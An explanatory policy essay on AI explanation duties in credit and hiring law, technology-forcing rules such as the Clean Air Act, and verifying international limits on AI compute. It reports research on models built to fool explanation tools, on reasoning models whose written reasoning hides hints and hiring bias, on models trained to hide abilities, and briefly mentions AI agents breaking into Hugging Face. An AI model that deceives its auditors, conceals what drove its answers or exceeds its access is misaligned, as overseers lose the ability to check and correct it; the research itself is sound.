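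Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant can't just tell her that her score was too low. The official commentary says that the reasons must be the actual ones and that more than four are unlikely to help. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders not to use a model so complex that they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons.

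Even a table of points doesn't settle which reasons are the main ones. The commentary lets a lender compare the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Here is an invented case:

| | Points for income | Points for credit history |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 15 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 27 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 25 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 5 points short on income and 12 on credit history, so her credit history is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 15 points short on income and 10 on credit history, so her income is the main reason. The lender may use either method, and both describe the scoring system correctly.

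Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital. The EU's Court of Justice settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, the firm said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing.

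An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. A second court then appointed an expert to work out what information the firm had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the formula and the value the firm had given her for each factor. It also included a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check her own.

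The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the procedure and the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because most people couldn't understand them. A company must explain its calculation even if it is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to an authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

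This arrangement makes sense because explaining a decision and checking the explanation require different information. "Equal weighting" was easy to understand but didn't account for the refusal. A judge with the formula and the customer's data could find out why the customer was refused. The firm already had a formula, so the dispute was about how much it had to disclose, not about a missing technique.

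A credit assessor can't avoid the duty to explain by leaving the final refusal to its client. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains that, under a 2023 ruling on the German firm SCHUFA, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it.

### When Article 86 starts

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions people make with the help of AI. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system. The article excludes AI in critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

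It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The amending law, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), postpones three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that none of these systems counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet require it to explain their decisions.

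The exemption for older systems also covers the organisations that use them, which helps the company's argument. A rejected job applicant might therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation from an employer that keeps using its 2026 software, though the GDPR would still help her if the software made the decision alone. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

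### Dividing a score between income and postcode

Many newer credit models combine their inputs in ways that a table of points can't represent. To find the main reasons for a score, lenders can use Shapley values, which come from a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used tool that applies this idea to explaining models.

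Suppose that a model scores the risk that an applicant won't repay, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.8. The method compares the scores the applicant would get if the model knew only some facts about her:

| Known to the model | Score, first convention | Score, second convention |
|---|---|---|
| Neither income nor postcode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income only | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Postcode only | 0.6 | 0.7 |
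| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the first convention, income adds 0.2 if the model learns it first (from 0.5 to 0.7) and 0.3 if it already knows the postcode (from 0.6 to 0.9). A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the possible orders:

income = (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25

postcode = (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15

The two values add up to 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9. Income has the larger value, so the lender names it as the main reason. Under the second convention, the same calculation gives 0.15 for income and 0.25 for postcode, so postcode becomes the main reason even though the model, the applicant and her score of 0.9 are unchanged.

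The conventions differ in how they handle a missing fact. Most models can't run with a blank input, so the software has to fill it in. If the income is missing, the software might average the model's scores over the incomes of all applicants, or only over those of applicants from the same postcode. Neither method is simply correct. Using all applicants' incomes can make the model score people who hardly exist, such as someone with a tiny income living on a very rich street. Using only incomes from the same postcode can attribute part of the score to the postcode even though the model never uses it, because the postcode reveals something about income.

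The lender could name both features if there were only two, but with hundreds of features and room for about four reasons, the convention may decide whether the postcode appears in the letter at all. An applicant who saw her postcode listed as a reason might suspect racial discrimination, since many American neighbourhoods are divided by race. The lender therefore has a motive to choose the convention that leaves the postcode out.

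The calculation also gets harder as models use more features. Twenty features have 1,048,576 possible combinations of known and missing facts, so software often estimates the values from a sample. Fast exact methods exist for decision trees, which are common in credit scoring. These methods remove the sampling error, but the lender still has to choose a convention.

### Testing the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested a different kind of post-hoc explanation, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. The researchers replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that reflected this learning should have changed completely. Some methods passed, but maps from others, including Guided Backpropagation, barely changed.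 These maps mostly traced the edges of objects, as a simple edge detector would, which may be why they looked convincing.

A method that passes this check could still be wrong in other ways. The result also concerns images, while most credit decisions use tables of figures. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) is closer to the legal problem because it used data on credit applicants and criminal defendants. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by altering the inputs and measuring how the model's output changes. Many of the altered cases look unlike any real person. The researchers exploited this by building a model that decided by race or sex when given a realistic case but used a harmless feature when given an artificial one.

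The explanations then often named the harmless feature, even though the model was discriminating against real people. The trick, which worked better against LIME than against SHAP, resembles Volkswagen's software, which recognised the emissions test. The experiment shows that a regulator can't treat an explanation that reveals no discrimination as proof that a model is fair, though it doesn't show that any lender uses the trick.

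Even an honest company can get conflicting explanations of the same decision from different methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including one on credit. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, how to rank them, and whether a feature had raised or lowered the score. The researchers also interviewed data scientists, who had no principled way to resolve such disagreements and sometimes trusted the method they knew best. Two methods may disagree because they answer slightly different questions, so disagreement doesn't prove that every method is wrong. But a law that requires "the" main reason doesn't specify which of those questions the company should answer.

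An authority could choose a method more easily if researchers agreed on how to score explanations. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites critics who say that interpretability has no agreed benchmark and that compliance with the AI Act depends on unsolved problems, including explainability.

### A language model's own reasons

Using a language model may not avoid these difficulties. An employer can ask it to assess an application and write down its reasons, but those reasons may have had little to do with its assessment, even if they are plausible.

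In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 only 39%.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the problem without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models paired questions, for example whether one thing is larger than another and then the reverse. A model that answers yes to both must have justified at least one wrong answer. They found systematic contradictions of this kind in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The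 test catches only contradictions, not consistent answers that leave out what influenced them, so Claude's low rate is compatible with its failure to mention hints.

Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in hiring, which the law covers. In *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild* (2025), they gave language models realistic hiring tasks and changed only the candidates' apparent race or sex. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, but their written reasoning gave no sign of it. An applicant given that reasoning as an explanation would not have learned of the bias, which the researchers found by changing the name and running the model again.

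All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse. In 2026, OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, which is not reassuring.

### Did the laws spread unreliable methods?

Some critics blame the law for the popularity of these methods. If a company must produce an explanation and nobody checks its accuracy, it will probably choose a cheap one that looks convincing. This is plausible, and the timing seems to fit, since research on explanations grew quickly after the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016.

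But other causes also contributed to the growth of explainability research in the same years. DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced a large programme on explainable AI in 2016 because soldiers and analysts needed to know when to trust a model. Companies were also putting machine learning into many more products and wanted to know why it failed. Some of the methods are older than the law. Researchers were making saliency maps for neural networks by 2013, and the LIME paper appeared two months before the EU adopted the GDPR. Many later papers mention the GDPR as a motivation, but a researcher can cite a law to show that a topic matters even if the law isn't why they chose it.

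Better evidence comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), for which Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. They found that most of the explanations went to the companies' own engineers, who used them to find faults in models. This points to commercial demand, because companies acting mainly on legal duties should mostly be writing explanations for customers and applicants. The sample was small, though, and a tool that a company bought for its engineers could later produce the explanations in its legal notices.

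American credit law also could have spread bad explanations in the decades before these methods existed, but lenders complied by using tables of points, from which they could read the reasons directly. The duty to explain may even have discouraged them from using more complex models, although simple ones were also cheaper and easier to build at the time. In the Austrian case, the firm responded to the duty with two words about weighting, which required no software.

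There is little support for the claim that explanation laws caused unreliable methods to spread. A convincing test would compare similar companies with and without the duty to explain, before and after it began. There is a stronger case for the narrower criticism that the laws let companies use unreliable methods, because they require explanations without setting a test of accuracy.

### Models that people can read

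Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks companies should use models that need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model in every case, because if it did, the company could use the explanation instead of the original. For example, an explanation that matches a lender's decisions for 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%.

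Rudin also disputes the common belief that simple models are less accurate. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

These rules were about as accurate on data from Florida as COMPAS, a commercial system that may use more than 100 pieces of information. Anyone can see that the rules treat young men differently from young women, and can object. A defendant assessed with a secret model would have to discover such a difference before objecting to it.

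Rudin proposes a rule against using opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposes a milder rule that would require companies selling opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. A regulator could apply either rule to credit scoring now because the techniques exist, but it would have to decide how hard a company must search for an interpretable model before concluding that none is good enough.

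The proposal is less useful for software that reads application letters or medical scans. A rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a person, unlike a rule about earlier offences. Even with a simple model, explaining a decision still involves some choices. The invented table of points was completely readable, but the main reason still depended on whom the lender compared the applicant with.

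### Reasons a person can contest

Another reply is that the law doesn't need a full account of what caused the model's output. When a loan officer refuses an application, nobody can inspect her brain, and her stated reasons may not be the real ones. The applicant can still show that the officer got a fact wrong or broke a rule. Similarly, the CJEU sees the explanation's main purpose as helping people state their view and contest the decision.

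The court's suggestion about changed data suits this purpose. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A company might tell the customer, "If your income had been €300 a month higher, you would have got the contract." The company or an authority can check this by running the model again with the higher income, without having to decide how to fill in missing facts. If the customer can prove that she already earns that much, the company has to correct its data and decide again.

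But several such statements may be true of the same decision. Perhaps two more years at her address would also have been enough, and the company can choose which change to mention. It might pick the least embarrassing one, or one she can't make, such as being ten years older. The statement also describes only the current model, so she could earn the extra €300 and still be refused after the company retrains it.

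One person's explanation also can't reveal a pattern across many people. A lender could give every applicant a true statement about income while its model applied a higher income threshold in some neighbourhoods than in others. To find this difference, someone has to compare groups, as New York's bias audits do, or change one characteristic and rerun the model, as Karvonen and Marks did. A rejected applicant can't do either with only the lender's letter, but an authority with access to the model can do both without understanding how it works inside.

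## Can a legal demand bring a missing technique into existence?

The duties on marks, erasure and explanations mostly led AI companies to use or adapt techniques that researchers already had. A technology-forcing rule is more ambitious, because it demands a result that no existing technique can deliver. The best-known success is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which gave carmakers about four years to cut some exhaust emissions by 90%.

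American officials had earlier taken the opposite view. In the 1950s, a Los Angeles County supervisor wanted to require emission controls on cars. The National Academies' *Co-evolution of Technology and Emissions Standards* recounts that the county's lawyers told him any such requirement would be void until someone had perfected a satisfactory device and put it on the market. This gave carmakers little reason to perfect one. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled.

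### A limit no production car could meet

The Act required 1975-model cars to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. It required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, wanted public health to determine the limits, even if industries would "be asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

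Congress also included what one senator called an "escape hatch". A carmaker could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a single one-year suspension if it had tried in good faith and could show that the technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences would independently study whether the technology was available.

Henry Ford II claimed that the timetable would require "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations", according to Time's *Two Key Decisions*. Five companies asked for the extra year, and William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused them all in May 1972.

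His evidence was thin, as the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) explains. The EPA had data on 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. The agency therefore made a forecast:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

One Chrysler test car emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. The EPA multiplied this by 0.67, which implied that the car would get cleaner with age, partly because its owner would replace the emission-control device once. The result was 0.18 grams, below the limit of 0.41. The National Academy used a factor of 2.5, which would have given 0.68 grams, above the limit. For General Motors, the EPA had no suitable car. It took GM cars without the device and assumed that a device tested mainly on Fords would work equally well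 on them.

In February 1973, the court told the EPA to reconsider. The carmakers' tests suggested that the technology was not ready, and the agency had not shown that its forecast was reliable. The judges also reasoned that an unnecessary delay would do little environmental harm, because 1974 models already had to be much cleaner than older cars. Refusing a necessary delay, however, could disrupt an industry that supported about one American job in seven.

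The D.C. Circuit judges did not believe that the government would shut down the car industry. They expected it to relax the limits at the last minute if one of the big companies failed to meet them. That would punish whichever company had prepared best, because cars with strict controls drove worse and its competitors could then sell cars without them. Companies therefore have a reason to fall behind when nobody believes the threat of a shutdown. The court thought that a planned one-year delay would make the final deadline easier to enforce.

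### How catalysts reached most new cars

Ruckelshaus granted the delay in April 1973 but set interim limits. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) gives these figures, in grams per mile:

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |
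| Interim national limit for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim Californian limit for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |

Ruckelshaus set California's limits so that every new car there would need a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that uses metals such as platinum to turn both pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. California accounted for about 10% of national sales, so carmakers could learn to mass-produce converters for that market without risking a nationwide shortage of parts.

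Converters spread much faster than Ruckelshaus had planned. He had expected most cars outside California to manage without them, but about 81% of new American cars had one in the 1975 model year, up from none in 1974. A *Science* article that Muskie (1975) had printed in the Congressional Record helps explain why. Engineers had been reducing emissions by adjusting engines in ways that wasted fuel. Converters cleaned the exhaust, so engineers could tune engines for efficiency again, and the fuel savings more than covered the added cost. General Motors, which had called converters out of the question for its 1975 models, put them in 85% of its cars.

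Suppliers did much of the development work. A case study by Tao describes how Johnson Matthey, a precious metals company new to the car market, developed a converter because the limits would create demand for one. Lead in petrol ruins catalysts, a problem carmakers couldn't solve alone, so the EPA required oil companies to make nearly lead-free petrol generally available by July 1974.

The original limits took much longer to reach. The EPA and Congress postponed deadlines in 1973, 1974, 1975 and 1977, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*. The 1975 postponement followed fears, which some researchers already thought exaggerated, that converters would emit harmful amounts of sulphuric acid. In 1977, Congress also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams per mile to 1. *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control* records that new cars first met the amended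 standards in 1981. By then most new cars had a three-way catalyst, which treats all three pollutants but needs electronic control of the air-fuel mixture.

The Act therefore forced the technique into use quickly, but the full result came up to six years late, and the Act accepted a smaller reduction for one pollutant. It was still a success. New cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made everyone's air cleaner* (2026), though later rules also contributed.

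*Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) found in patent records that both carmakers and suppliers innovated under the American emissions limits of 1970 to 1998. Patents can't show what would have happened without the law. But carmakers had been promising better engines since the 1950s, and Europe required new emissions controls only after they had succeeded in the United States, so it is hard to see what else would have produced catalytic converters as quickly.

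### Batteries, guns and encrypted messages

California tried to repeat this success in 1990. It required that 2% of the cars the largest carmakers sold in the state from 1998 have no exhaust emissions, rising to 10% in 2003. Compliance would have been easy to check, but the only realistic candidate was the battery car, which was expensive and had a short range. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, calls the quota overreach and says it prompted a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development. The state dropped the early quotas and weakened later ones.

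That verdict now looks too harsh. California kept the programme, other states copied it, and Tesla earned money in its early years by selling surplus credits to carmakers that had missed their quotas. In 2022 the state adopted a rule requiring all new cars to be electric, hydrogen-powered or plug-in hybrids by 2035. Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for that rule in June 2025, and California sued to restore it. The quota was not the only reason electric cars developed, since makers of phones and laptops had paid for much of the early work on lithium batteries.

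California's microstamping law of 2007 failed more completely. It required new models of semi-automatic pistol to stamp a microscopic code on each cartridge case, so that police could trace a case found at a crime scene. The requirement would take effect only once the state had certified that patents did not restrict the technique. A gun-rights group paid to keep the inventor's patent in force, and the state did not issue the certification until 2013. Manufacturers then introduced no compliant pistols. They didn't have to, because the law, according to CalMatters, exempted models that the state had already approved. The legislature replaced the requirement in 2023.

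New Jersey's 2002 law on smart guns, which fire only for an authorised user, gave opponents an even stronger reason to keep a technique off the market. Thirty months after one production model qualified, all new handguns sold in the state would have to be smart guns, according to *N.J. Attorney General Rejects Brady Campaign Bid to Trigger Handgun Ban* (2014), published by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA. In 2014, a Maryland dealer dropped his plan to sell one, the Armatix iP1, after threats from people who feared that the sale would trigger the law. New Jersey's acting attorney general later found that the iP1 did not meet the legal definition.

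In 2019, New Jersey replaced the ban with a milder requirement that every dealer stock at least one approved smart gun within 60 days of a state commission approving the first. The commission did not begin meeting until 2022, according to NRA-ILA (2023). The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)* reports that the commission approved performance standards in June 2023 but is still creating the process for listing a gun.

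The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a messaging service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. A service could scan messages on the phone before encrypting them, but many security researchers think this would defeat the purpose of encryption. As the bill neared its final vote, a minister told Parliament that Ofcom could issue an order only where it was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom began consulting on those standards in December 2024.

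A legal deadline may not produce a scanner that reports a message's contents and also keeps the message private. If privacy means that nobody else can learn anything about a message, no engineer can build such a scanner. Legislators would have to choose how much privacy to give up, and waiting for a better scanner would only postpone that choice.

### Why the converter succeeded

Hart reviews research on environmental rules and lists twelve conditions that make innovation more likely, but warns that none guarantees it. Five conditions, most of which overlap with his, explain much of the difference between these cases. The cases are few and famous, so they can suggest which conditions matter but can't prove it.

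The EPA could measure the result it wanted, and in June 1971 it published the limits together with the test procedure. The carmakers and the agency argued fiercely about what a car would emit after 50,000 miles, but they didn't dispute what the 0.41-gram limit meant.

Engineers also had a plausible way to meet the demand. The National Academies define a technology-forcing standard as one that requires techniques already shown to work experimentally or in a pilot, which is narrower than demanding an invention. In 1972 carmakers and suppliers were testing five main types of emission control, and the problem was making one durable and cheap. Battery cars were much further from that point in 1990, and nobody has shown a way to scan encrypted messages without weakening their privacy.

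The companies could pay for the research, and so could suppliers who hoped to sell them the solution. But a company also needs a reason to spend the money. The car limits applied to new cars of existing designs, while Californian gun makers could keep selling their old models. Hart notes that exempting existing products slows innovation by making compliance cheap.

A smaller penalty can be more credible than a large one. Nobody believed the EPA would shut down the car industry, but it could carry out a threat to require catalytic converters in one state. The power to adjust the deadline also made the demand more credible, because the EPA could postpone the full limits without giving up on them. However, repeated delays taught carmakers that lobbying could work.

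### Forcing a measurement

AI laws often lack the first of these conditions. No accepted test shows that a model is aligned, so a law that fined developers 10% of revenue for failing to align their models by 2030 would be unenforceable when the deadline arrived. A bigger fine would make companies spend more on passing whatever test the regulator adopted, which might not make the models safer.

A legislature could require companies to develop a better test, but the regulator would then need a way to judge it. Sometimes there is one. For example, researchers can train a model to hide an ability, then check whether an evaluation finds it. If a law required evaluations to find, say, 90% of abilities hidden this way, developers would have a measurable target. The target would be imperfect, especially for alignment, because planted faults may not resemble accidental ones.

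Leading AI developers can pay for research, although makers of small apps often can't. The other four conditions vary more between the demands that legislators have made or might make:

| Demand | Measurable result | Plausible path | Credible penalty | Adjustable timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content marks | Yes for presence, partly for robustness | Yes, but not against every attack | Yes for large companies | Yes, the EU duty follows the state of the art |
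| Erasure from models | Failures show, success hardly does | Retraining works but costs too much | Weak, since deleting a large model is drastic | Little, the duty already applies |
| Explanations | Yes for some statements, no for "the" main reason | Yes for tables of figures, unclear for language models | Yes, courts can order disclosure | Little, most duties already apply |
| Capability tests | Partly, with planted abilities | Yes for some dangers | Yes if the duty is to test, less so if it is to test well | Yes, through "state of the art" wording |
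| Proof of alignment | No | None that researchers agree on | No, it could mean banning every frontier model | No duty exists yet |

Content marks, particularly the shared detection service that companies still lack, are the best candidate for a technology-forcing rule. An inspector could submit marked text from ten companies to one service and count how many of the companies' marks it recognised. Engineers know roughly how to build such a service, and a missed deadline would justify an ordinary fine.

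A legislature could set an erasure target that researchers can measure on small models, where they can afford to retrain a copy without the deleted data and compare it with the model that went through erasure. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, much as a catalyst that worked at 4,000 miles might have failed by 50,000. The EPA could check the catalyst by driving a car for the remaining 46,000 miles. To be as certain about a large model, a regulator would have to pay for the retraining that the method was meant to avoid.

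The case that a legal demand could produce a missing technique is weakest for proof of alignment. A rule could still require developers to fund research on it, and accountants could check that they did, but the rule would not require the research to succeed.

### Paying for the technique

Governments can also pay for a technique instead of demanding it. Public research funding suits problems where nobody can yet define success precisely, because experts can recognise promising work without a fixed standard. The UK's AI Security Institute started a fund for alignment research in 2025 with about £15 million. But nobody has to use the results. Text watermarks, for example, were available for years before the EU's legal requirement led Anthropic to adopt one.

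A prize costs little if nobody wins it. In 2004, the military research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a desert course of about 140 miles, and no vehicle got even 8 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Anyone could see whether a vehicle had reached the end. But a prize for an aligned model would need a test for alignment that doesn't yet exist, and so would a law that demanded such a model.

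Under a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product if somebody makes it. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies had already developed most of the vaccines, so the money probably did more to increase supply than to prompt invention. A government could make a similar promise to buy sealed computing environments for auditors, which have few private customers. A promise to buy would have less influence over frontier models, because their developers have plenty of other buyers.

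California now puts public money into a tool and requires its use only once it is ready. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* sets out the stages of the state's new firearm law. In July 2025, the department found that engraved firing pins can stamp a readable code. It then had to publish performance standards, license producers of the pins and, by July 2026, give at least one producer a grant or contract. By July 2027, it must decide whether pins or finished pistols are available at a reasonable price. The requirement that dealers sell microstamping pistols starts in January 2028, but only if the department has found the technique both workable and available.

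This protects companies from a demand they can't meet, but it can also let them control the start date. The EU avoided that problem when it rejected a conditional start for its high-risk rules. Under SB 452, the state pays outside producers to make the pins, and a gunsmith can install them, so gun makers can't stop the law by refusing to design new pistols.

A legislature could copy this design for AI by funding several groups to build a shared watermark detector or a better capability test, then requiring developers to use the first one a public institute certifies. But while an outsider can make a firing pin without the gun maker's help, an outsider can hardly build an unlearning method or a monitor for a closed model without access to its weights. The law would therefore have to require developers to give toolmakers that access before it imposed any other requirement on them.

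## Can states agree to limits on AI that they cannot yet verify?

A government can require developers on its own territory to use a safety tool it has paid for, but it can't require developers in a rival country to do the same. If two governments agree to limit AI, each therefore needs a way to verify that the other is keeping to the limit. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies warned in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that the tools for such an agreement don't exist.

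### What the employees asked for

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, mainly because they expect AI systems to take over much of AI research. They proposed no limit, and Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down now.

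*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, gives the letter's full text with 1,224 signatures, and Willison, a software developer, gives a later total of 1,324. Signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early count included 546 names from Anthropic (roughly 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (roughly 3%) and 199 from Google (roughly 2%).

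OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter was therefore less independent of management than most employee petitions. The companies have a commercial interest in an arrangement that would also slow their competitors. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI had already called in June for an international organisation that could slow frontier development.

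Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI is likely to cause human extinction, complained that the letter played down the danger. But the letter's mild wording let people sign the same request even though they disagreed about whether to slow down.

### What the United States and China have done

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release.

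Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi called for more coordination on safety risks (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

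None of these accounts mentions a limit on training or a way to check one. The military promise would be very hard to verify, because neither army will show the other its command systems. Even the records might not help, since an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it leaves much the same log as one who considers each one.

The two countries are also in a dispute over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent says China is ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy while it tries to build its own. Using Chinese chips could make verification harder, because the United States can require Nvidia to put a monitoring device in its chips but can't require the same of a Chinese manufacturer. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

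### What each side would need to know

Suppose two governments agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. To check compliance, each would need to know where the other's advanced chips were and what they were running. It would also have to add up the work that different chips did on the same model, because a developer could otherwise evade the ban by dividing a large run into smaller ones.

Ansari (2026) assesses 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The table gives the main ones for these tasks. The readiness ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, not an expert panel's judgement.

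| What a state must establish | Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | Analysis of trade data | Usable now | Covers shipments, not later use |
| Who holds the chips | Registry of every advanced chip | Near-term | Needs chipmakers in every country |
| Where the chips are | Timing of a chip's replies | Near-term | Gives only a rough location |
| Who is using them | Customer checks by cloud providers | Near-term | Misses companies that own their chips |
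| What they are running | Software that classifies workloads | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Unproven against disguise |
| What they are running | On-site inspection | Usable now | Needs many inspectors |
| Whether a run exceeds the limit | Meters inside chips | Needs research | No tested prototype |
| Whether a run exceeds the limit | Proof of training | Needs research | Not yet provably secure |

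To locate a chip, a trusted server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres round trip, because nothing moves faster than light. The chip must then be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which is enough to show that a chip in Germany has not gone to China. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

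Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. If 20 of 1,000 computing jobs are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Inspectors could check all 68. The bigger problem is that nobody has systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their work.

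Customer checks have a similar gap. The language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could in theory have hidden this by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Cloud providers that didn't share information would each see only ordinary customers.

A meter inside the chip would be harder to avoid. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to falsify them. A stronger design would put a separate processor in a sealed case, where it would count operations and erase its secret keys if someone broke in. Nobody has built one and tested it against physical attack.

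In a proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights during training. An inspector then repeats a few stretches of the run and checks that the results match the saved weights. Repeating them would reveal valuable secrets to the inspector, so one proposal is to do it on a computer cluster that both sides trust. Inspectors would also have to account for the chips not used in the declared run.

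### Legislating for tools that don't exist

Ansari advises governments not to pass laws that rely on research-stage mechanisms as if they already existed, because this would create "unenforceable mandates that erode regulatory credibility". Ansari instead recommends that governments fund the research and start on chip registries and customer checks in the meantime.

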